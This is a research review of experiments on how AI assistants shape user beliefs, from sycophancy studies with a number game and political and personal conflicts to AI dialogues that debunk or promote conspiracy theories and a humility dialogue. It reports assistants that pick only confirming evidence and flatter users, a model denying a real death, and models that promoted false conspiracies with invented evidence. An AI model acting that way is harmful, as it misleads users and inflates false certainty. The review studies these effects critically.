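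A simple number game shows how large the error can be. Players see sequences of three numbers from 1 to 10, and the true rule is that all three must be even, which allows 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences. After seeing 2-4-6, a user thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers". The narrower rule allows only 2-4-6, 4-6-8 and 6-8-10.

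The user proposes the narrower rule, and the assistant offers 6-8-10. If this were a random draw, its probability would be 1/3 under the narrower rule and 1/125 under the broader one, a likelihood ratio of almost 42. The user's odds therefore rise from 1.5 to 62.5, and their confidence in the narrower rule, which is wrong, rises from 60% to 98%.

A real random draw would probably have corrected the mistake, because 122 of the 125 permitted sequences don't go up by two. A user who knew how the assistant chose its examples would have had no reason to become more or less confident in the guess, because an assistant that always picks one of the three sequences fitting the guess will offer 6-8-10 a third of the time, whichever rule is true.

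Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't move:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The proof assumes that users propose each rule with a probability equal to their confidence in it. In the number game, 60% would propose the narrower rule. The other 40% would propose the broader one and get random even numbers, since those fit their guess. After one example, about 61% of users would be 98% sure of the narrower rule and 39% would have ruled it out. Average confidence in the narrower rule would still be 60%, but every user would be certain or nearly certain. If everyone proposed the rule they thought more likely, they would all end up 98% sure of the narrower rule, which is wrong, so real users could do worse than the proof implies.

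### The number game with real users

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a similar game with GPT-5.1. The game was adapted from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The true rule was again that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, proposed a rule and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. They did the same after each of two further sequences from the assistant.

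| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary assistant had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, though very few of them found the rule. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find it, but they became much less confident, which is appropriate when a guess keeps failing. The assistant could mislead people without stating anything false, because the sequences that fitted their guesses also obeyed the true rule.

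Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Also, 16% of people given random sequences dropped out before their final rating, compared with 2% of those given confirming ones, though this could hardly explain a 66-point gap in confidence.

A fifth group used an assistant that was instructed to praise participants' thinking but not told how to choose sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the ordinary assistant. That difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that praise alone kept participants from finding the rule.

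### True facts and warned users

Kartik Chandra and colleagues modelled longer conversations in which a user voices a hunch, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a bolder version. According to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, they found that even an ideal Bayesian reasoner can become convinced of something false in this way. Restricting the chatbot to facts doesn't prevent this, because it can still select the ones that favour the hunch. Warning users about sycophancy helps only partly, because a biased selection still contains real information that they can't simply ignore.

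The article calls this spiral "structurally guaranteed", which is too strong for users who know exactly how the chatbot selects its facts. For such a user, the likelihood ratio in favour of a false claim averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 99 is at most 1 in 99. Someone who starts at even odds therefore has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a false claim, however long the conversation lasts. Real users don't know exactly how the facts are selected. If they get only a general warning, they know to discount what they read but not by how much, and those who discount too little will still become overconfident.

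### Political opinions

Selected facts also seem to affect certainty about politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their view, challenged it or had no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

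In brief conversations, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people reduced both extremity and certainty.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed with it. One-sided facts were the main cause of the increases in extremity and certainty, even though a few minutes of such facts are rarely a good reason to become more certain. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number game, in which the choice of examples mattered and praise had no clear effect.

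Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They may therefore have made too little allowance for selective evidence from the sycophantic chatbots, where it was most needed. Subtle agreement may be especially hard to notice. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* summarises research by Sun and Wang in which people often found an AI more authentic when it quietly adjusted its position towards theirs.

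### Conflicts with other people

Agreement also affects how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people talked to an AI about a conflict from their own lives.

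People who received agreement felt more "in the right". On a seven-point scale, the differences were 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these judgments.

The agreeing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. This resembles the missing sequences in the number game, but the analysis was exploratory and can't show that the omission caused the effect.

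The rating scale measures how right people think they were, not how sure they are. The experiments also had no neutral group, so agreement may have raised the ratings, criticism may have lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A group that received no advice would have avoided this problem.

### An assistant told to be objective

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one was instructed to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change.

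Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective version (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). The interval is wide because falls were rare. If each version handled a quarter of the 600 discussions, confidence fell in about 21 discussions with the objective version and 5 with the ordinary one. The test for any difference among the four versions gave p = 0.056 after correction for multiple outcomes, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

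Average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the change did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the ordinary one (3.6%), which is hard to explain if agreement simply protects confidence. Some participants may have distrusted the eager agreement, or the ordinary version's rate may have been low by chance.

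The study did not assess whether lower confidence fitted the evidence better. Compared with the ordinary version, the objective one also moved people towards opposing the proposals, so it may have persuaded some of them to take the other side instead of leaving them less sure.

### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the others. About 1,500 Americans each made ten of 30 possible decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to divide savings between a bank account and shares, and how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a short chat with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or after a chat with the same models instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

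The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. To find out whether it pushed people further apart, the researchers compared those leaning towards a higher choice with those leaning towards a lower one:

change in polarisation = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

The ordinary assistant lowered choices by 0.113 standard deviations among people who leaned towards higher ones and raised them by 0.103 among people who leaned towards lower ones. This reduced polarisation, the gap between the two groups, by about 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

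With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap hardly changed (−0.03). The extra sycophancy prevented most of the movement towards the middle, but left people's choices no further apart than if they had decided alone.

Participants rated how sure they were that their choice was close to the best one, and this certainty followed a different pattern. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each assistant changed certainty and errors compared with deciding alone.

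| Assistant | Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | Certainty, other tasks | Errors, tasks with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.14 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| More sycophantic | +0.17 | +0.19 | −0.04 (not significant) |

People who used the ordinary assistant made smaller errors, so some of their extra certainty was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann take the increase in certainty as a sign that people found the conversations informative. But the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty at least as much, even though people rated it slightly less useful and it improved their accuracy less. (A simpler analysis did find that it significantly reduced errors, by 0.10.) Greater certainty is therefore weak evidence that a user has learned anything.

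The more sycophantic assistant also made its users more confident, compared with people who decided alone, that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured. The difference in confidence between people with opposite leanings grew by 0.12 standard deviations, even though their choices moved no further apart.

### Why the results differ

Conlon and Schwardmann's findings conflict much less with those of Batista and Griffiths and of Rathje and colleagues when people's choices are considered separately from their certainty. A person who planned to give a stranger $3 may decide on $2 after a chat with an assistant and feel surer of the decision than before. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding about choices is reassuring, but their findings on certainty are close to those of the other researchers.

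The results also depend on how much contrary evidence the assistant mentions. Suppose five considerations bear on a decision, three for an option and two against, and each doubles or halves the odds. A user who starts at even odds and thinks only of the three in favour reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. If the assistant mentions all five, the two new points should lower the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, even though most of the answer supports the user. If it mentions only the three familiar points, confidence should stay at 89%, but a user who mistakenly counts them again as new evidence will reach 64 to 1, or 98%.

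Conlon and Schwardmann suggest a similar explanation, that people are more likely to have overlooked points against their leaning than points for it. In their data, the assistant moved users' choices towards the middle less when a larger share of its considerations supported the user's leaning. This share predicted the effect better than flattery did, which fits the importance of one-sided facts in the political experiments.

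The studies made different comparisons too. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chat with no chat. Rathje and colleagues found effects from chatbots told to agree or disagree, but Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. Ordinary assistants may therefore be less polarising than those told to agree. But the ordinary assistant in the number game was no better than one told to confirm guesses, so an assistant that raises counterarguments about savings may still fail to test a user's hypothesis.

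The effect of sycophancy may also depend on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that it could do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake, as in politics or personal conflicts. Their results on moral tasks, such as sharing money, are inconclusive on this point. The estimated change in polarisation was −0.07 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no effect.

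All of these experiments measured people's views during or soon after the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend across the ten decisions, but most people finished them in about an hour. Months of agreement could have a different effect, especially if people keep returning to assistants that agree with them.

### Which assistants users prefer

People tend to prefer agreement to criticism. In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were 13% more willing to return to an AI that had endorsed their behaviour than to one that had criticised it. Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. On a five-point scale, Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect. They also rated it lower for satisfaction and trust. But in a separate test where a user repeatedly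 argued for wrong answers, 82% of the objective version's final answers were correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Users' preference for agreement seems to have a limit, however. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Developers may therefore gain little by making assistants more agreeable, but they risk lower ratings by making them less agreeable. They might avoid those lower ratings by changing how an assistant disagrees. Naveed and Fain's instructions altered tone and agreement together, so their participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

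## What AI debunking dialogues change in believers and what they leave unchanged

An assistant can also argue against what a user believes. Most experiments on this use conspiracy theories, and debunking dialogues have considerably weakened people's belief in them. This is surprising if, as many psychologists have thought, such theories satisfy needs such as a desire for certainty or control, because evidence should then do little to weaken belief. It is less clear whether believers become better at judging evidence or only accept a different conclusion.

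### How a debunking dialogue works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, introduced the procedure that most later studies follow. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained what evidence or events had led them to it. A language model summarised their answers in one sentence. Participants then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning "uncertain", and the researchers analysed only those who gave at least 50.

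A randomly chosen majority of participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received their reasons, their rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to abandon the theory. The control group talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, everyone rated the same sentence again.

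Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both experiments, the treatment group lost about a fifth of its initial belief. Researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after 10 days and two months and found no significant rebound in belief. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

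The paper contained errors. Phelan reported in *Science*, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a code-merging mistake had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected files as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Some of the original figures may therefore be slightly off, but the main effect looks secure.

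Other experiments make it unlikely that participants were only trying to please the researchers. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the theory lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. A third group had the unrelated chat and then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. This message made it clear what the researchers wanted, but the dialogue still lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the message did. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) similarly studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. AI dialogues reduced their confidence in the claims more than a simple statement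 that the claim was incorrect did.

How much of the effect lasts depends on the study and the analysis. Among Rabb and colleagues' treated participants, the average rating fell from 82.3 to 67.4 right after the conversation and was 70.3 about a month later, so 80% of the fall remained. But when the researchers used each person's immediate change to predict their change a month later, they estimated that only 49% of the effect persisted. They attribute most of the difference between the two figures to the control group, whose ratings also declined over the month.

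### Which parts of the conversation matter

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 people, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
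| 1 | AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Unrelated chat | 1.4 |

Removing facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it used analogies and stories and asked them to think of the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. Specific empirical claims, such as that the flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod to hold it out, appeared less than once per conversation, compared with about 13 times in the other versions.

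The single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. A back-and-forth conversation may add something, but most of the effect came from reading one reply, so participants had little need to practise questioning their own reasoning. A lasting improvement in judgment would probably require that practice.

The experiments could detect only fairly large differences between versions, about 6 to 7 points in the first experiment, so the warning about the AI's aims may have weakened the effect slightly without the experiments detecting it. In principle, it should have. An AI instructed to argue one side will look for counterarguments whether the conspiracy theory is true or false, so finding some is weak evidence against the theory. The arguments themselves can still be strong, since the rod in the moon-landing flag explains why the flag appeared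 to wave regardless of who points it out.

An analysis of the conversations fits this account. Belief fell more when the AI's first message contained more evidence and rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. Efforts to build rapport had no detectable relationship with belief change. Belief fell by about 2 more points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in generative AI, but it still fell by almost 11 points among people with relatively low trust.

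### What a fall in belief says about uncertainty

In the second of these experiments, participants' average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If these ratings are probabilities, the odds in favour of the theory fell from about 4.1 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is about twice as probable if the theory is false as if it is true would produce this change.

For many well-known theories, that response is too small. Suppose the AI's arguments favoured "false" by 20 to 1, which is modest for the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Someone who began at 80.5% should then end at 17%, a fall of about 63 points. A fall of 14.6 points gives an updating coefficient of 0.23, where 1 means updating by the correct amount. By this standard, the average believer was still too resistant to the evidence after a successful dialogue.

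However, reactions varied widely around the average. Among people who began above 50, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. The remaining 77% still leaned towards the theory or ended at exactly 50.

In the 2024 paper's first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below 50 on the belief scale, and the paper describes them as having become "uncertain". That label doesn't fit the scale, because it includes someone who drops from 90 to 5 but excludes someone who drops from 100 to 55. To show how many people became unsure, researchers would have to report how many ended near the midpoint.

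Even ending at 50 would be an ambiguous result, because the evidence on the Moon landings is not evenly balanced. A person who ends there has moved in the right direction but still treats the question as more open than the evidence warrants. Debunking experiments mostly concern claims that are almost certainly false, so the ideal response is a firm conclusion. This makes them better suited to measuring whether people give up unjustified certainty than whether they can tolerate doubt when the evidence warrants it.

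### Open-mindedness twelve days later

A dialogue might also change how people treat evidence in general. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues report relevant unpublished data from the first 2024 experiment. About 12 days after the conversation, 365 people from the treatment group and 258 from the control group completed a six-item questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking.

The treatment group rated its own open-mindedness 0.04 standard deviations higher than the other group did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.20. In the same experiment, belief in the theory fell by 1.15 standard deviations. The conversation greatly changed what people thought about one theory but had little or no effect on how open-minded they considered themselves.

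This makes a large or even moderate gain in self-reported open-mindedness implausible. Participants were assigned at random, and almost the same proportion of each group returned (78.0% and 78.7%), so selective dropout is an unlikely explanation. But the interval still includes a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. With these group sizes, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

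The result also provides little evidence about skill, because the questionnaire measures a disposition, and scores on such questionnaires do not predict whether people judge evidence by which side it favours. A participant might have become slightly better at spotting a weak argument without thinking of themselves as more open-minded. The averages could also be equal because opposite changes cancelled out, for example if people who changed their minds came to see themselves as more open-minded and people who resisted the AI came to see themselves as less so.

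Finally, participants had only one conversation, lasting about eight minutes, in which the AI tried to refute a particular theory. The result does not rule out an effect from months of such conversations, or from a dialogue meant to make people reflect on their own fallibility.

Costello and colleagues mainly studied the reverse, whether open-minded people respond more to the dialogues. Participants one standard deviation above average in open-mindedness changed their belief by an estimated 3.7 points more than someone of average open-mindedness. The evidence for this is weak because the Bayes factor was 1.09, meaning the data were about equally probable with or without such a relationship. If the relationship is real, open-mindedness helps people respond to a debunking dialogue, but the dialogue does not noticeably make them more open-minded.

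The effect did spread to other conspiracy theories. In the first 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants rate 15 popular ones before and after the conversation. Belief in those they had initially endorsed fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group, and a difference of 5.3 points remained after two months. This is the best sign in these experiments of a change beyond the topic discussed.

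The drop in belief in the other theories does not meet the definition of transfer for a lasting gain in judgment, because participants got no new evidence to weigh. They may have looked harder at their reasons for believing those theories, or they may have concluded that the AI or the researchers considered all such theories false. Either would lower ratings of false theories, so those ratings alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

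Participants in the second experiment also became more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory they had discussed. Ignoring a source of false claims is often sensible, but this change also suggests that many participants now regarded the question as closed.

### Conversations held before the facts were known

A debunking dialogue comes closer to testing tolerance for uncertainty when the truth is still unknown. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each run within days of a political shooting. The first followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when somewhat more was known about the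 gunman.

The analysis covered 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, who had all written something that a model classified as conspiratorial or possibly conspiratorial. Some discussed their suspicions with a version of Google's Gemini, some read a list of 15 established facts, and some debated cats and dogs with the AI. The debunking dialogue lowered belief in people's own theories more than the chat about cats and dogs did, by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively.

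With few facts available about the Trump shooting, the AI argued differently than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. The share of its sentences devoted to facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower, and the share of sentences stressing what nobody yet knew was 7.2 points higher. It also asked more open questions and referred more often to credible sources. In one conversation, it distinguished between a lack of full transparency and a deliberate cover-up. In the Kirk experiment, its mix of arguments was closer to usual.

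Participants who discussed the Trump shooting became less confident in a conspiracy without trusting the official explanation significantly more. In the Kirk experiment, trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat. The Trump result looks more like a gain in tolerance for uncertainty than anything in the experiments on older theories, because participants gave up some confidence in one answer without adopting another. That would also have been the right response, since officials had hardly explained the motive.

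The evidence for this reading is thin, though. The estimated rise in trust after the Trump shooting was 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 6.5, so the two experiments may not differ on this measure. The researchers did not randomly assign the AI's strategy, and the experiments also differed in their events, participants and versions of Gemini. To find out whether stressing the unknowns leaves people more comfortable with an open question, the researchers would have to compare it with a factual rebuttal of the same theory.

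One of the outcomes is also hard to interpret. Participants rated how strongly they believed there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind each shooting, and the dialogue lowered these ratings by about 7.6 points in both experiments. But a few days after the Trump shooting, important facts about the gunman's motives were undisclosed. A lower rating could therefore mean that a participant had become less suspicious of a plot, and so was probably better informed, or had become more convinced, wrongly, that nothing was missing.

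An AI can also be confidently wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Removing these conversations hardly changed the immediate results. But a user who couldn't check the news would have had to decide whether to keep a true belief or accept the AI's articulate denial of it.

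A follow-up survey tested whether the effect carried over to a later event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second would-be assassin, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about that incident. Those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue were less likely to think that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. The odds ratio was 0.52, which would correspond, for example, to a fall from 50% to 34%. They were also less likely to expect the truth to stay hidden from most people.

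The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and had a preregistered analysis, but it found weaker effects. A few weeks after Kirk's death, a gunman attacked a church in Michigan. Among 872 returning participants, those who had had the debunking dialogue were no less inclined to suspect a conspiracy behind the attack (the estimated difference was half a point, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but when the researchers adjusted for differences in who had returned, the gap fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

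A second attempt on the same man's life is much closer to the original topic than an attack on a church, so the dialogues may have affected only how people saw similar cases. Chance is an equally good explanation. Neither follow-up gave people evidence about the new event to test whether they weighed it correctly, so even the positive result shows only that people were less suspicious.

### Using the same method to promote conspiracy theories

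If the dialogues work because people judge evidence well, an AI should be less able to persuade them of something false than of something true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. The AI had permission to lie in all but the third experiment.

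| AI model | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

In the first two experiments, people moved about as far towards the theories as away from them, although a fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. When the AI promoted a theory rather than debunking it, participants in the first experiment also rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more.

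Participants had no easy way to check what they read. A fabricated document and a real one look the same in a chat window, so someone who moves towards a false claim that appears well supported isn't necessarily reasoning badly. But for the same reason, a change in belief after a dialogue is no evidence that the person has distinguished good evidence from bad.

One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and confidence fell to 10%. That final figure is the closest to the truth, but a person who goes from near-certainty to strong disbelief in one sitting has mostly followed whichever argument came last. Corrections also lowered belief across the group. In the first experiment,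 it fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

The researchers did find one possible advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Part of this difference may come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, so a typical participant could fall 40 points and still give the theory a 15% chance, but would have to reach 95% to rise as much.

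Debunking had a clearer advantage in what people would say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would probably post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, even though private belief rose by more than 20 points on the confidence scale. People may need more confidence to post a claim than to report believing it in a survey, because posting a false claim can damage their reputation.

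Instructing the AI to be accurate protected users more than their own scrutiny did. In the third experiment, GPT-4o was told to persuade users with only truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, while GPT-4o remained roughly as good at debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 behaved this way without being told to be accurate. It promoted theories as instructed in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14 points even in the group where it was supposed to raise it.

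An AI can mislead people with accurate claims by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the promoted theories rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 points in the third. A sycophantic assistant creates the same problem when it picks true examples that fit a user's guess.

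### Warnings that the AI is biased

People might protect themselves by trusting a biased assistant less. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when users hear that an AI favours the other political party. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a view that conflicts with the consensus among economists, for example that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to persuade them of the consensus view.

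Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. The warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

Republicans read a warning that the AI had learned from sources skewed towards Democrats, and Democrats read the reverse, so at most one of the warnings could have been right about which way the AI leaned. Both groups became less responsive to arguments that most economists would accept, and the effect did not differ significantly between them.

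Warned participants wrote more and argued back more than those who had seen no warning, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign that they were defending their party's side. But a careful person would also argue back against a source they had reason to distrust. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the AI always defended the consensus. If it had sometimes defended a misconception, the researchers could have checked whether the warning made people better at resisting bad arguments or just harder to persuade of anything.

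In *Just the Facts*, by comparison, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect. The studies' topics and scales differ, but people may object less to a persuasive assistant than to one that seems to belong to their opponents. For judging evidence, though, the assistant's aim to persuade often matters more than its apparent allegiance, because that aim determines which facts it leaves out.

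### Better judgment or successful persuasion

The best evidence that debunking dialogues engage people's judgment is that facts worked much better than stories and empathy, so participants were not yielding to friendliness or accepting claims just because a machine made them. Costello and colleagues argue that people must have thought seriously about the arguments, because their changed opinions lasted for two months and opinions based on superficial cues tend to fade.

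A person who weighs evidence well should think about arguments, respond more to strong ones than to weak ones, and keep a true belief when an AI attacks it. The 2024 experiments include a small test of the last of these. In 1.2% of cases, participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and this result differed significantly from that for the other theories. But the estimate for the true cases alone, a rise of 6.5 points with an interval from −39 to 52, is very imprecise. It is also unclear whether participants recognised bad arguments or GPT-4 Turbo had few arguments to offer against a documented programme.

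A lower belief rating is therefore good evidence that the AI persuaded people. In most of these studies it also means their beliefs became more accurate, because the theories were false and the AI mostly used true facts. It is not yet evidence that their judgment improved, since the same kind of conversation raised belief in false theories when the AI argued for them, and self-reported open-mindedness was no higher 12 days later. The two-month result shows that people kept their new opinion of the same statement, but it does not show that they could assess a different statement.

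Researchers are still testing whether such conversations can also make people more open-minded, according to a project description from the John Templeton Foundation. A convincing test would give participants new evidence on unfamiliar claims, including some alleged conspiracies that turned out to be real, and check whether their confidence rose for the real conspiracies as readily as it fell for the other claims.

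## Dialogues that make users question their own views

An assistant can ask users to think about how often their beliefs in general might be wrong, or draw them into an argument where they have to deal with the other side, without attacking a particular belief. Debunking dialogues hardly changed people's view of their own open-mindedness 12 days later, but those conversations were about the Moon landings and similar theories, not about open-mindedness. A conversation about fallibility has produced a larger and longer-lasting change, at least on a questionnaire.

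### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 American adults to one of two kinds of text conversation with GPT-4.1. Half the participants discussed intellectual humility in three stages of four minutes each. In the first, they recalled its main ideas and explained them in their own words. In the second, they applied the ideas to given scenarios and analysed their own responses. In the third, they came up with situations where humility helps or a lack of it causes problems, and justified their examples. The order follows Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks mental tasks from remembering up to creating.

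The AI kept its replies to about 20 to 40 words. Each one responded to what the participant had just written and ended with one open question, a method usually called Socratic. The other 200 participants spent the same amount of time talking to GPT-4.1 about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Participants rated the same six statements about their own humility before the conversation, straight after it and 14 days later, and 346 of the 400 completed all three questionnaires. Straight after the conversation, the average on the seven-point scale had risen by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.187 points (95% confidence interval 0.108 to 0.265). Two weeks later the difference was again 0.187 (0.096 to 0.279).

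Mahjabin and Baten describe this as persistence without detectable decay. That is accurate, but their interval for the change in the effect between the two measurements extends about 0.09 points in each direction, so the data are compatible with a loss of almost half the gain.

They also report a Hedges' g of 0.46 straight after the conversation and 0.41 after two weeks. Hedges' g is the difference between groups divided by a standard deviation, so its size depends on which standard deviation is used. Here it appears to be that of people's changes in score, which was 0.45 in the humility group and 0.34 in the control group. Pooling these gives about 0.40, and dividing the difference of 0.187 by 0.40 gives about 0.47. But people's starting scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.763, and 0.187 ÷ 0.763 is only about 0.25. A gain of that size would move an average person up to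 about the 60th percentile. The larger figure shows how clearly the effect stands out from ordinary fluctuation in scores, while the smaller one better shows how much humbler people rated themselves compared with everyone else.

### How many people changed

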